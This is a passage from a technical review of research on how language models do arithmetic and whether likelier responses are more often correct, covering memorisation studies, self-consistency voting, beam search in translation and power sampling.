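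Juan and colleagues also give good evidence that Gemma has a fairly abstract representation of number. They gave it additions and subtractions as text and as images, and found the part of its activity that determined the answer for each format. Text and images used different directions, but a rotation and a change of scale converted one into the other well enough to recover 91% of the effect. The model also seems to work out both digits before writing the first. When two answers had the same first digit, swapping one part of their internal representations left that digit unchanged but changed the second digit to the other answer's in 77.6% of cases.

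Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that Llama 3 models use a shared core of neurons for arithmetic in equations, word problems and code. This suggests that the models don't store arithmetic entirely separately for each template. The format still affected accuracy. Llama 3 8B got 96.9% of multiplications right in code, 75.4% as equations and 65.3% as word problems.

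Naganna and colleagues then took arithmetic problems that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the multiplications. They conclude that the model fails because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses a different mechanism. That is plausible, but these neurons are in the later layers, where the answer is already forming, so the transfer may simply copy over the right answer without showing why the model failed in the less familiar format. The neurons also did not always follow the same rules. Only 30.6% fell into exactly the same categories in all three formats, although the categories overlapped substantially.

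There is still no unified understanding of how LLMs do arithmetic (*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, 2026). However, none of these studies supports the simplest memorisation account, in which a model looks up "226 − 68 = 158" as a stored line of text.

### Copying the last number

Even if a model can do arithmetic, its final answer may not depend on the arithmetic in its reasoning trace. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) studied how three small models (1 to 2 billion parameters) get from a finished trace to an answer. Liu edited the trace, added the marker that normally comes before the answer, and let the model generate the answer.

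When Liu added a sentence giving a wrong answer to the end of a correct trace, Qwen and Llama copied the wrong number 87–95% of the time, while Gemma copied it 12–19% of the time. Qwen copied the number 89% of the time when it was introduced as the answer, but only 21% of the time when it followed the word "Note". This looks like a learned template in which the model gives the number after "the answer is" as its final answer.

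Another experiment shows that the copying can hide an ability to calculate. Liu kept the correct intermediate steps but replaced the final result with a wrong number, and Qwen's accuracy was 7.6%. When Liu cut the trace off before the result, leaving no final number to copy, accuracy rose to 39.9%. In most of the cases Qwen recovered, the answer was one operation away from the last step shown.

Liu's experiments show that these small models can give a final answer a high probability just because the same number came before it, so that probability is weak evidence that the earlier steps are valid. Copying the last number is usually sensible, because a trace normally ends with its result, and a model might treat an added sentence as a correction. The experiments don't show how the model wrote the trace in the first place, which may have involved real calculation.

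Larger models copied much less. The rate was 9.5% for Qwen with 7 billion parameters and between 4.5% and 31.7% for Llama with 8 billion, depending on which wrong number was used. Liu tested only those two models at that size, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable, so the shortcut may mainly affect small models.

### Memorising and learning rules in one model

There is evidence that the same model can both use templates and learn rules. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate the two by editing a model's weights. Loss curvature measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises as its weights move in a given direction. Averaged across texts, curvature is high in directions that many texts depend on but low in a direction that matters only for one memorised passage, because moving the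 weights that way barely affects other texts.

The researchers removed low-curvature directions from three layers of OLMo 2 7B. Its exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
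| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Arithmetic falls between recitation and logical reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model repeated its original solution word for word until the last sum, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the edit removed memorised sums or specialised machinery for exact calculation. A bag of narrow heuristics would fit the latter explanation.

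The clearest evidence that the two can develop together comes from logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. Then Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. If Bob instead says that at least one of them is a knave, then Ann is a knave and Bob is a knight.

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* defines a memorisation score as the proportion of all puzzles that a model solves in their original form but not after a small change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those after the change, its score is 0.3. An unreliable solver would also score above zero, so the useful comparison is between a model's scores on puzzles it trained on and on new ones.

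The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles that all had the same number of people, between two and eight. Memorisation scores were generally higher on the training puzzles than on new ones, reaching about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles. But accuracy on new puzzles also rose, even when they had more or fewer people than the training puzzles. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the answers supplied, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none.

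As training went on, Llama's memorisation score rose, but the model failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were changed. This is possible because it was solving more puzzles overall. In a hypothetical example, a model first solves 40 of 100 puzzles and fails 30 of those after they are changed. Later, it solves all 100 and fails 50 after the change. Its score rises from 0.3 to 0.5, but the share of solved puzzles it fails drops from 75% to 50%.

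Llama improved on new puzzles even when every training answer gave at least one person the wrong role. Memorising those answers could not have helped, so Llama must have learned something from the parts that were right. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all the training answers were wrong, but it did when no more than half were wrong.

The rules that the models learned were still tied to familiar wording. When the researchers redefined the roles so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, accuracy was almost zero. They suggest that the models ignored the new definition because knights are usually honest. Fine-tuning had taught Llama to solve puzzles of new sizes, but it did not teach it to solve puzzles with the roles swapped, although the logic was no harder.

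## Is a likelier answer more often correct?

A model can give a wrong answer a high probability, but likelihood could still be a useful guide to correctness if this happens rarely enough. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, found that its usefulness depends on which responses are compared. Likelier responses are often more accurate when compared across different problems, but likelihood usually does little to distinguish correct from incorrect responses to the same problem.

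### Four kinds of comparison

The study covers base and post-trained versions of seven open models: Qwen3 in four sizes, two Qwen2.5 models and Olmo 3 7B. That makes 14 models, although the paper's list of contributions gives 12. The largest has about 8 billion parameters. Zenn and Geiping used up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks: MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (academic subjects), MedQA (medical exam questions), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and IFEval (following instructions about the form of an answer).

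They also used eight decoding methods, which are ways of turning token probabilities into a response. Four adjust the choice of each token separately. The baseline, low-temperature sampling, raises every token's probability to a power (4 in the main comparisons) and rescales the results, which makes likely tokens even more likely. The other three discard unlikely tokens by different rules. The remaining four methods favour responses that are likely as a whole. Best-of-N keeps the most likely of N samples, beam search extends several partial responses at once and drops the less likely ones, and two methods approximate the power distribution.

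With these ingredients, Zenn and Geiping made four kinds of comparison. The numbers in the examples are invented.

| Comparison | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within a dataset | Model, benchmark and decoding method | The response to problem 1 has a log-probability of −15 and the response to problem 2 has −60. Is the first more likely to be right? |
| Within a prompt | Model, method and problem | Two responses to problem 1 have log-probabilities of −15 and −22. Is the first more likely to be right? |
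| Within a method | Model, benchmark and method, but not its settings | A lower temperature raises the average log-probability from −50 to −35. Does accuracy rise too? |
| Across methods | Model and benchmark | Best-of-N gives an average of −30 and low-temperature sampling gives −35. Is best-of-N more accurate? |

The researchers limited responses to 3,072 tokens and turned off Qwen3's long reasoning mode because the sampling methods they were comparing take a lot of compute. When they turned the mode back on, the models often ran out of tokens before answering. We can therefore conclude little from the results about models that reason at length.

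### Responses to different problems

Within a dataset, likelier responses were usually more accurate. The correlation was strongest on MATH500, where it was nearly perfect in the example shown for Qwen3-8B-Base. It was weaker but positive on most of the other benchmarks. The correlation depended mainly on the benchmark and on whether the model was post-trained, and very little on the decoding method.

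The "nearly perfect" correlation is between group averages. Zenn and Geiping sorted the responses by log-probability into ten equal-sized groups, then correlated each group's average log-probability with its accuracy. This averages away most of the variation between individual responses. If accuracy rose in even steps from 50% in the least likely group to 59% in the most likely, the correlation could be 1, yet likelihood would barely help to predict whether any particular response was right. Rank correlations on the individual responses showed the same pattern across benchmarks but were less extreme.

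Length could in principle explain the link, since hard problems tend to need longer solutions. But the rank correlations hardly changed after length normalisation.

On IFEval, likelier responses were less often correct for base models and slightly more often correct for post-trained models. Zenn and Geiping suggest that the base models had seen little text of people following instructions. This would fit the cipher experiments, in which the correct answer was sometimes an unlikely string. If an instruction forbids commas, the most natural paragraph probably breaks it.

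The link between likelihood and correctness also tended to be stronger where the model was more accurate. Across combinations of model, benchmark and method, the correlation between accuracy and the strength of this link was 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. But the results cluster by benchmark, so other differences between the six benchmarks could explain part of this trend.

### Changing the method or its settings

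Even if likelier responses are more often correct, making a decoding method produce likelier responses did not reliably improve its accuracy. Changing a method's settings almost always changed the average likelihood, but when likelihood rose, accuracy fell about as often as it rose.

Comparisons between methods were similarly mixed. Many methods beat low-temperature sampling in both likelihood and accuracy on some benchmark, especially MATH500. None did so consistently, even when Zenn and Geiping chose each method's best settings after seeing the results. Some methods that discard unlikely tokens produced responses that were less likely but more accurate. Beam search produced unusually long responses and often did badly on both likelihood and accuracy, perhaps because the software's version divides scores by length.

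### Responses to the same problem

For each prompt, Zenn and Geiping sampled 32 responses at low temperature and calculated the rank correlation between likelihood and correctness. The correlations were negative as often as positive. Even with no real relationship, correlations based on 32 responses would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the averages are more informative. These were close to zero on every benchmark except MATH500, where the average was positive. Low-temperature sampling may have hidden a weak relationship, since it produces few unlikely responses to compare with the likely ones.

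An average correlation of zero could also result from positive correlations on some problems and negative ones on others. Some evidence supports this. The correlation tended to be higher on prompts the model answered correctly more often, though with a lot of overlap. One possible reason is that the likeliest responses follow the model's usual approach. If that approach is right, most mistakes are slips, and a slip usually involves an unlikely token. If it is wrong, as when a model applies the famous Monty Hall solution to the version with the special sheep, a correct response has to depart from it and will tend to be less likely.

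### Is likelihood measuring difficulty?

Likelihood might predict correctness across problems because it reflects how easy each problem is for the model. An easy problem would then tend to get a response that is both likely and correct. This would not help in choosing between two responses to a hard problem, since picking the likelier one does not make the problem easier. It would also explain why methods that raise likelihood do not reliably raise accuracy. Zenn and Geiping did not directly test this interpretation of their results.

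Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, use an example to show how large the effect could be. A model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine responses right on the first and one right on the second. Every response to the first question has a score of 1, and every response to the second has a score of 0. Across all twenty responses, a randomly chosen correct response has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one 90% of the time, counting each tie as half. But within either question all the scores are tied, so the figure is 50%, no better than guessing.

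Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for splitting the overall figure into its two sources:

overall = λ × (same-problem figure) + (1 − λ) × (different-problem figure)

Here λ is the proportion of correct–incorrect pairs whose responses answer the same problem. In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs are same-problem pairs, so λ is 0.18. The figure is 0.5 for same-problem pairs and 81/82 for different-problem pairs, and weighting these by λ and 1 − λ gives 0.9 overall. If a study uses only one response per problem, λ is zero, and even a perfect overall figure is no evidence that the score helps in choosing between responses to the same problem. This applies to Zenn and Geiping's within-dataset results for best-of-N, because best-of-N keeps one response per prompt.

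Differences in difficulty between real problems can be large enough to produce high scores. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 responses was correct from the model's success on its other attempts at the same problem. Without using the response itself, this method ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 87.3% of the time. Bulut also trained a simple classifier on a smaller model's internal activity after the first four tokens. It scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496 within problems. These experiments did not involve likelihood, so they only show that difficulty could explain a result like Zenn and Geiping's.

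Zhou and colleagues ran a closer test. They sampled many responses from five models, including Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. These models did write long reasoning traces. They scored the traces with four measures of certainty, averaged over tokens. The measure closest to likelihood is the log-probability of the model's top token at each position, which equals the written token's log-probability whenever the model writes its top choice. The most informative measure overall was the logit gap, the difference in log-probability between the top token and the twentieth most likely.

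Every measure predicted which questions a model would usually get right better than it predicted which responses to a given question were right. The logit gap scored 0.740 between questions and 0.615 within them, while the top-token measure scored 0.659 and 0.528. The top-token measure was therefore barely better than guessing within questions overall, but its score there ranged from 0.471 for Gemma 4 26B to 0.667 for the smaller Gemma 4 E4B.

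Zhou and colleagues then left out the questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, which removes the most extreme differences in difficulty. The logit gap's between-question figure fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and its advantage over the within-question figure was no longer statistically clear. The top-token measure still had a clear advantage. These results support the idea that much of the signal across problems comes from difficulty. They also mean that the advantage depends on a mix of easy and hard questions, so it might be small on a benchmark whose questions are about equally hard.

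The timing of the signal also supports this. The first thousand tokens of a response ranked questions almost as well as longer sections did, but the opening tokens barely predicted whether that response would be correct. Signs that a question is hard for the model can often appear at the start, before the model makes the mistake that decides the outcome.

Calibration has the same limitation, because a perfectly calibrated confidence score can still be useless for choosing between responses to the same question. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. It assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every response to an easy question and 0.05 to every response to a hard one, so the score can't distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones within a question.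 In their experiments with real models, asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 gave better-calibrated scores than length-normalised likelihood. But when a correct and an incorrect response to the same question were compared, the correct response received the higher rating 56.1% of the time and had the higher likelihood 59.0% of the time.

### Early attempts to pick the likeliest response

Researchers were choosing responses by likelihood well before these studies. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, and tested it on 164 programming problems. A version with extra training solved 37.7% of them with one attempt. When the researchers sampled 100 programs per problem and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. For 77.5% of the problems,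 at least one of the 100 programs passed the tests. Choosing by likelihood gained 6.8 percentage points, about a sixth of the 39.8 that a perfect choice would have gained.

Length normalisation was important. Choosing by the total log-probability, which favours short programs, could be slightly worse than choosing at random.

A year later, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, compared two ways of choosing an answer from several solutions sampled from a version of GPT-3. One took the answer from the solution with the highest log-probability. The other, self-consistency, took the most frequent final answer. Choosing by log-probability improved accuracy, but self-consistency improved it much more.

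### Should likelier responses get more votes?

Votes can also be weighted by each response's likelihood. Wang and colleagues tried several versions of this with PaLM-540B, a large Google model, using 40 sampled solutions to each GSM8K problem.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| One solution, taking the top token at each step | 56.5% |
| Majority vote | 74.4% |
| Votes weighted by length-normalised likelihood | 74.1% |
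| Votes weighted by raw likelihood | 59.9% |
| Highest average raw likelihood per answer | 56.3% |
| Highest average length-normalised likelihood per answer | 22.1% |

Length-normalised weights made almost no difference because the solutions all had similar scores. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model could not distinguish well between correct and incorrect solutions.

The last row shows the result of averaging each answer's scores, which ignores how often the answer appears. A wrong answer that appears once with a slightly higher score can therefore beat a right answer that appears 25 times. With many different wrong answers among the 40 solutions, there is a good chance that at least one will.

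Weighting votes by raw likelihood fails differently, because likelihood varies so much between responses. One response with a log-probability of −20 gets as much weight as about 22,000 responses with −30 each. The weighted vote is then almost the same as picking the most likely response, and its accuracy was close to that of a single solution.

There is also a mathematical reason to be careful with raw weights. Sampling already produces each response in proportion to its likelihood, so a plain majority vote estimates the total probability of an answer over all the ways of reaching it. Weighting by likelihood counts that probability twice. The expected weight of an answer is then proportional to

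Σ P(response)², summed over the responses that give that answer

Suppose a model can reach the right answer through ten differently worded solutions, each with a probability of 0.06, and a wrong answer through one stock solution with a probability of 0.4. If we sample solutions and count each as one vote, the right answer should win by 60 to 40. If we instead weight each vote by the solution's raw likelihood, the right answer's expected total per sample is 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, while the wrong answer's is 0.4² = 0.16. The wrong answer then leads by more than four to one because all its probability is in one familiar wording.

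Consistent with this, Zenn and Geiping found that majority voting often beat probability-weighted voting on Qwen3 models with low-temperature sampling. They attribute this to the lack of a consistent correlation between probability and correctness among responses to the same prompt. When they sampled from the power distribution instead, neither voting method was consistently better.

Taubenfeld and colleagues did find that weighting helped, in tests on nine post-trained models and four benchmarks. They weighted each response's vote using its length-normalised likelihood, and tuned the strength of the weighting for each model on a tenth of the data. Ten weighted responses matched the accuracy of about 14.6 unweighted ones. With the number of responses fixed at ten, weighting raised accuracy by only 0.8% in relative terms.

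Tuning probably explains some of the difference from the other results. At one extreme, it turns the method into an ordinary majority vote, so the method can stay close to a majority vote when a model's likelihood is uninformative. The 59.0% figure also suggests that the likelihood carried a little information. Taubenfeld and colleagues got better results with a different score. They asked the model whether its response was correct and used the probability it gave to the digit 1, which stood for "yes". This score favoured the correct response in 62.3% of pairs, and ten responses weighted by it did as well as 18.6 unweighted ones.

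### Confidence near the end of a response

Averaging a model's certainty over a whole response mixes tokens that bear on its correctness with many that do not. Zhou and colleagues found that models were more certain about digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation than about ordinary words. They were also more certain about the later pieces of a word than about its first piece, probably because the beginning of a word often determines the rest. A response with many equations can therefore get a higher average than one written mostly in prose, even if its answer is wrong. Filtering out predictable tokens is not a simple remedy, because removing the later pieces of words did not consistently improve the scores.

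Scoring the right part of the response helped more. Scores from the final tokens separated right from wrong responses to the same question better than scores from the opening did. For the logit gap, this separation measured 0.633 using the final answer alone, compared with 0.615 using the whole response. Zhou and colleagues applied this to a vote among 256 responses, ranking them by their average logit gap over the last 500 tokens and giving higher-ranked responses more weight. Accuracy averaged over the five models rose from 78.71% to 79.71%. Four models improved, while GPT-OSS-20B did very slightly worse.

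They also used the early signal to decide how many responses to sample for each question. Sampling stopped once 32 responses had started with enough certainty, and otherwise continued to 256. Combined with the weighted vote, this method reached 79.54% accuracy with 17.6% of the tokens. Most of the practical benefit therefore came from recognising easy questions rather than choosing better answers to hard ones.

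The result of a vote is hard to change, even with a good score. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five responses give the same wrong answer. The score ranks the correct response above the others, giving it a weight of 2 and each wrong response a weight of 1, but the wrong answer still wins four to two.

Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tried to use changes in confidence during a response to judge whether it is correct. They measure confidence at each token as the average of −log P over the model's 20 most likely options. This average is high when one option has nearly all the probability, because the other 19 then have very low probabilities. Unlike likelihood, it does not depend on which token the model wrote.

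A small neural network was trained to predict correctness from the confidence values, without seeing the question or the text. It predicted correctness better than a simple average of the values over the end of the response. The values near the end were again the most useful. Since the network learned from responses marked right or wrong, its success shows that the confidence values contain information about correctness, but not that a likelihood score would reveal it without such training.

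The effect on voting was small. With 128 responses per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, weighting the votes by the network's predictions raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on part of MMLU. Each test set had 300 questions, so the gains amount to about two, one and two questions respectively. The network's accuracy at judging individual responses was more promising, but Liu and colleagues measured it across all questions together, so some of it may reflect differences in difficulty between questions.

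The network also did little better than chance with the same model on ReClor, a multiple-choice benchmark with tempting wrong options, but it did much better with a 7-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues point out that a coherent line of reasoning can still lead to the wrong option on this kind of test, and the model might then be as confident as when it is right.

### Accepting or rejecting one step

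Checking each reasoning step separately makes it possible to replace a bad step before it affects the rest of the solution. In *From Tokens to Steps*, a small model drafts each step, and a larger model rewrites it if it fails a check. The check combines the step's lowest token log-probability with a "grounding" score, which estimates how much the model's attention goes to the problem and the steps already accepted. Both scores are rescaled, and the system accepts a step if

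0.3 × (likelihood score) + 0.7 × (grounding score) ≥ 0.7

A step with a grounding score of 1 is accepted whatever its likelihood score, but a step with a grounding score of 0.8 needs a likelihood score of at least 0.47. A perfect likelihood score is not enough on its own for a step to be accepted.

The version that used only likelihood was less accurate than the combined check. With two Qwen2.5-Math models, it scored 83.2% on MATH500, compared with the combined check's 85.4% and 83.0% for the larger model alone. On GSM8K, the figures were 94.5%, 95.8% and 94.7%, in the same order. The paper attributes the gap to a likelihood check accepting some steps that are confident but poorly grounded in the problem.

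The likelihood-only version roughly matched the larger model while letting the smaller one write some of the steps, so the likelihood check may have caught some errors. But the system also drafted 16 versions of each step and chose the one most similar to the others. The main comparison does not include a version that makes this choice and then accepts every step, so it is unclear how much the check contributed.

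## Does sampling the likeliest outputs improve reasoning?

Best-of-N chooses only among the responses a model happens to generate, which may not include its most likely ones. Other methods search directly for more likely responses. Such searches often made machine translation worse, but more recently they have produced large gains on mathematics and programming benchmarks.

### Better search, worse translations

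Beam width is the number of partial outputs that beam search keeps at each step. A wider beam usually finds likelier outputs, but likelier translations are not always better. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found that, in almost all cases, widening the beam improved translations only up to a point. The best width was between 4 and about 30, depending on the language pair. Wider beams than that reduced quality, mainly because the translations became too short. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) calls this the "beam search curse".

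Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used exact search to find the most likely German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. They could do this because every extra token lowers an output's log-probability, so the search can abandon a partial translation once it scores below the best complete one found so far. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most likely translation was empty. BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with a human one from 0 to 100, was 2.1 with exact search and 30.3 with beam search with a width of 10. Beam search avoided the empty translations only because it often failed to find the most likely output.

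An empty output can be the most likely one even when its likelihood is low. If a model gives each of the 20 tokens in a correct translation a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a likelihood of about 0.012, so an empty output with a likelihood of 0.02 is more likely.

This preference for short outputs causes much of the damage. On about half of the test set, Stahlberg and Byrne made exact search match the length of the human translation, and it scored 37.9, slightly better than beam search's 37.0. With length normalisation, exact search scored 36.4. *Multi-Sentence Resampling* (2021) found that length normalisation prevented any decline at beam widths up to 800. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (2021) found no decline even without a remedy when models had to produce a form of a word, such as "sang" from "sing", so the likeliest output is not always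 a bad one.

Wider beams can also find bad outputs of normal length. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found that English–French models sometimes copied the English sentence instead of translating it, which they can learn to do from untranslated sentences in the training data. The copying rate rose from 2.6% at a beam width of 1 to 3.5% at a width of 20. The first copied word is unlikely, so a narrow beam usually drops it. But once copying has begun, each further word is easy to predict, and the copy soon becomes more likely than the real translations. Similarly, a stock solution with one wrong number can score highly because most of its words are easy to predict.

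### Power sampling

The strongest evidence in favour of likelier outputs comes from Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They did not look for the single likeliest response. Instead, they sampled from the power distribution, which raises the likelihood of every complete response to an exponent α and rescales the results to sum to one:

π_α(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / Σ P(y′ | x)^α, summed over all responses y′

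An exponent of 1 gives the original model. With an exponent of 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Karan and Du compared this with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct final answers. They had used GRPO to train the same models on competition mathematics.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
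|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Power sampling comes close to GRPO on mathematics and beats it on programming, which is impressive because it needs no reference answers or training. The programming result is less impressive for Phi, because GRPO made that model worse at programming. Sampling at low temperature also accounts for most of the gain in several results. On MATH500, it accounts for 19.4 of Qwen's 25.2-point gain and takes almost no extra compute.

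Power sampling is easy to confuse with low temperature, which raises probabilities to a power token by token instead of for whole responses. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, show that the power distribution chooses the next token in proportion to

P(token)^α × Σ P(rest | token)^α, summed over every way of finishing the response

Low temperature uses only the first factor. Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary model that has to add 2 and 2. It plans with probability 0.4 and guesses with probability 0.6. It answers 4 with probability 0.95 if it planned and 0.55 if it guessed. Its only other answer is 5.

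With an exponent of 4, low temperature makes the model guess 84% of the time, because guessing was the likelier first step. The power distribution reweights complete responses, so the likeliest one, planning and then answering 4, rises from 38% to 55%. Across all four possible responses, accuracy is 71% for the original model, 74% at low temperature and 86% with the power distribution.

That advantage disappears if the model can express its plan in several ways. With four equally likely wordings, for example, each correct planned response has a likelihood of 0.095. At an exponent of 4, all four together get only about 2% of the probability, and accuracy drops to 70%, while low temperature still gives 74%. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove the general result that, compared with low temperature, the power distribution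 favours tokens whose continuations are concentrated on a few strings. It can therefore favour stock phrasing as well as a decisive line of reasoning.

### How the sampler works

Nobody can add up the likelihoods of all possible responses, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two of them:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
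2. The sampler picks a random position in the response so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The sampler keeps the new version with probability A, or always if A is above 1. Otherwise, it returns to the old version.
4. After ten rewrites, the model adds another block and the process repeats.

The acceptance value is

A = [P(new)^α / P(old)^α] × [q(old | new) / q(new | old)]

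where q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new version when the sampler has the old one. The second ratio corrects for the fact that some versions are easier to propose than others. If both are equally easy to propose and the exponent is 4, the sampler always accepts a likelier version, and it accepts a version half as likely one time in 16.

With enough rewrites, this procedure samples from the power distribution. Ten rewrites per block may not be enough, and even that many requires about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500. Ji and colleagues' method is up to about ten times faster. It estimates the second factor in their formula by generating short continuations. Its accuracy was similar on MATH500 and often higher on the other benchmarks.

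### When does a higher exponent help?

A short derivation shows exactly when raising the exponent makes correct responses more common. For a single prompt, let r(y) be 1 if response y is correct and 0 if it is not, and let s(y) be its log-probability under the original model. Expected correctness at exponent α is

R(α) = Σ r(y) π_α(y)

Since π_α(y) = e^(α s(y)) / Z(α), where Z(α) is the sum that rescales the probabilities, its logarithm is α s(y) − log Z(α). As α increases, this logarithm changes at the rate s(y) − Z′(α)/Z(α). The last term is the average of s under the power distribution, E(s), so

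dR/dα = Σ r(y) π_α(y) [s(y) − E(s)] = E(rs) − E(r)E(s) = Cov(r, s)

The rate of change of expected correctness is therefore the covariance between correctness and log-probability. Tomihari and Sato published this identity in May 2026. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, add that when every response is simply right or wrong, the covariance equals

R(1 − R) × (average log-probability of correct responses − average log-probability of incorrect ones)

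Sharpening, or raising the exponent, helps only while this gap is positive, which is not mathematically guaranteed. Most power sampling studies rely heavily on MATH500, the one benchmark where Zenn and Geiping found a positive average correlation between likelihood and correctness within problems.

Tomihari and Sato tested the identity by replacing correctness with artificial rewards that varied in how they were related to log-probability. The gain from power sampling grew roughly in line with the covariance, and the reward fell when the covariance was negative. They also applied power sampling to a model with random weights. Its average log-probability per token rose from −13.4 to −12.4, but every answer was still wrong.

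The covariance must be measured under the power distribution, so its sign can change as the exponent rises. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) describes a problem with several correct solutions and one wrong solution that is more likely than any of the correct ones. Suppose three correct solutions have a likelihood of 0.2 each, one wrong solution has 0.3, and 100 other wrong solutions share the remaining 0.1.

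| Exponent | Three correct paths together | Likeliest wrong path | Other wrong paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 1.25 | 62.6% | 34.6% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 57.1% | 42.8% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 37.2% | 62.8% | under 0.1% |

At first, sharpening helps by removing the 100 unlikely wrong paths, because correct responses have a higher average log-probability (−1.61) than wrong ones (−2.63). Once those paths are almost gone, the average for wrong responses approaches −1.20, which is higher than −1.61, and further sharpening makes a correct response less likely. At very high exponents, nearly all the probability goes to the single likeliest response, which is wrong in this example.

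Karan and Du found that an intermediate exponent of 4 worked best on MATH500, although accuracy was fairly stable from 2 upwards. A real benchmark includes both problems where the likeliest response is right and problems where it is wrong, so average accuracy can stay stable while accuracy rises on some problems and falls on others.

### Sampling or searching?

The gains in Karan and Du's experiments might not depend on the power distribution. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) argues that practical samplers simply search for likely responses. At high exponents, almost every rewrite the Metropolis–Hastings sampler accepted raised the likelihood, as in a simple hill-climbing search.

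They found a similar problem in Power-SMC, a faster method that writes many responses in parallel and periodically replaces low-weight responses with copies of high-weight ones. It started with 64 responses but ended with only six distinct beginnings. Changing the exponent also made little difference to the likelihood of its outputs, which should not happen if it samples from the power distribution.

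Talwar and colleagues compared Power-SMC with cruder methods. One version of best-of-N writes 16 responses, keeps the four likeliest partial responses after every 64 tokens, and copies them to restore the full number. They also trained models to match the power distribution much more closely, using the model's own log-probability as a reward. These are the results on MATH500:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
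|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Best-of-N by average log-probability | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N by total log-probability | 62.6% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N with copying | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Trained to match the power distribution | outputs too short | 78.4% | 43.6% |

The version with copying came within one point of Power-SMC on all three models, which supports the idea that the gains come from search. It did worse than Power-SMC on GPQA, where ordinary best-of-N by average log-probability slightly beat Power-SMC. Both differences amount to only one or two of the 198 questions.

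Matching the power distribution more closely gave uneven results. It worked best for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which also improved on GPQA, from 35.1% with low-temperature sampling to 41.0%. For Phi, it did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500. The base Qwen model began producing very short responses, probably for the same reason that the likeliest translation is often empty. The other samplers may avoid this only because they approximate the power distribution badly.

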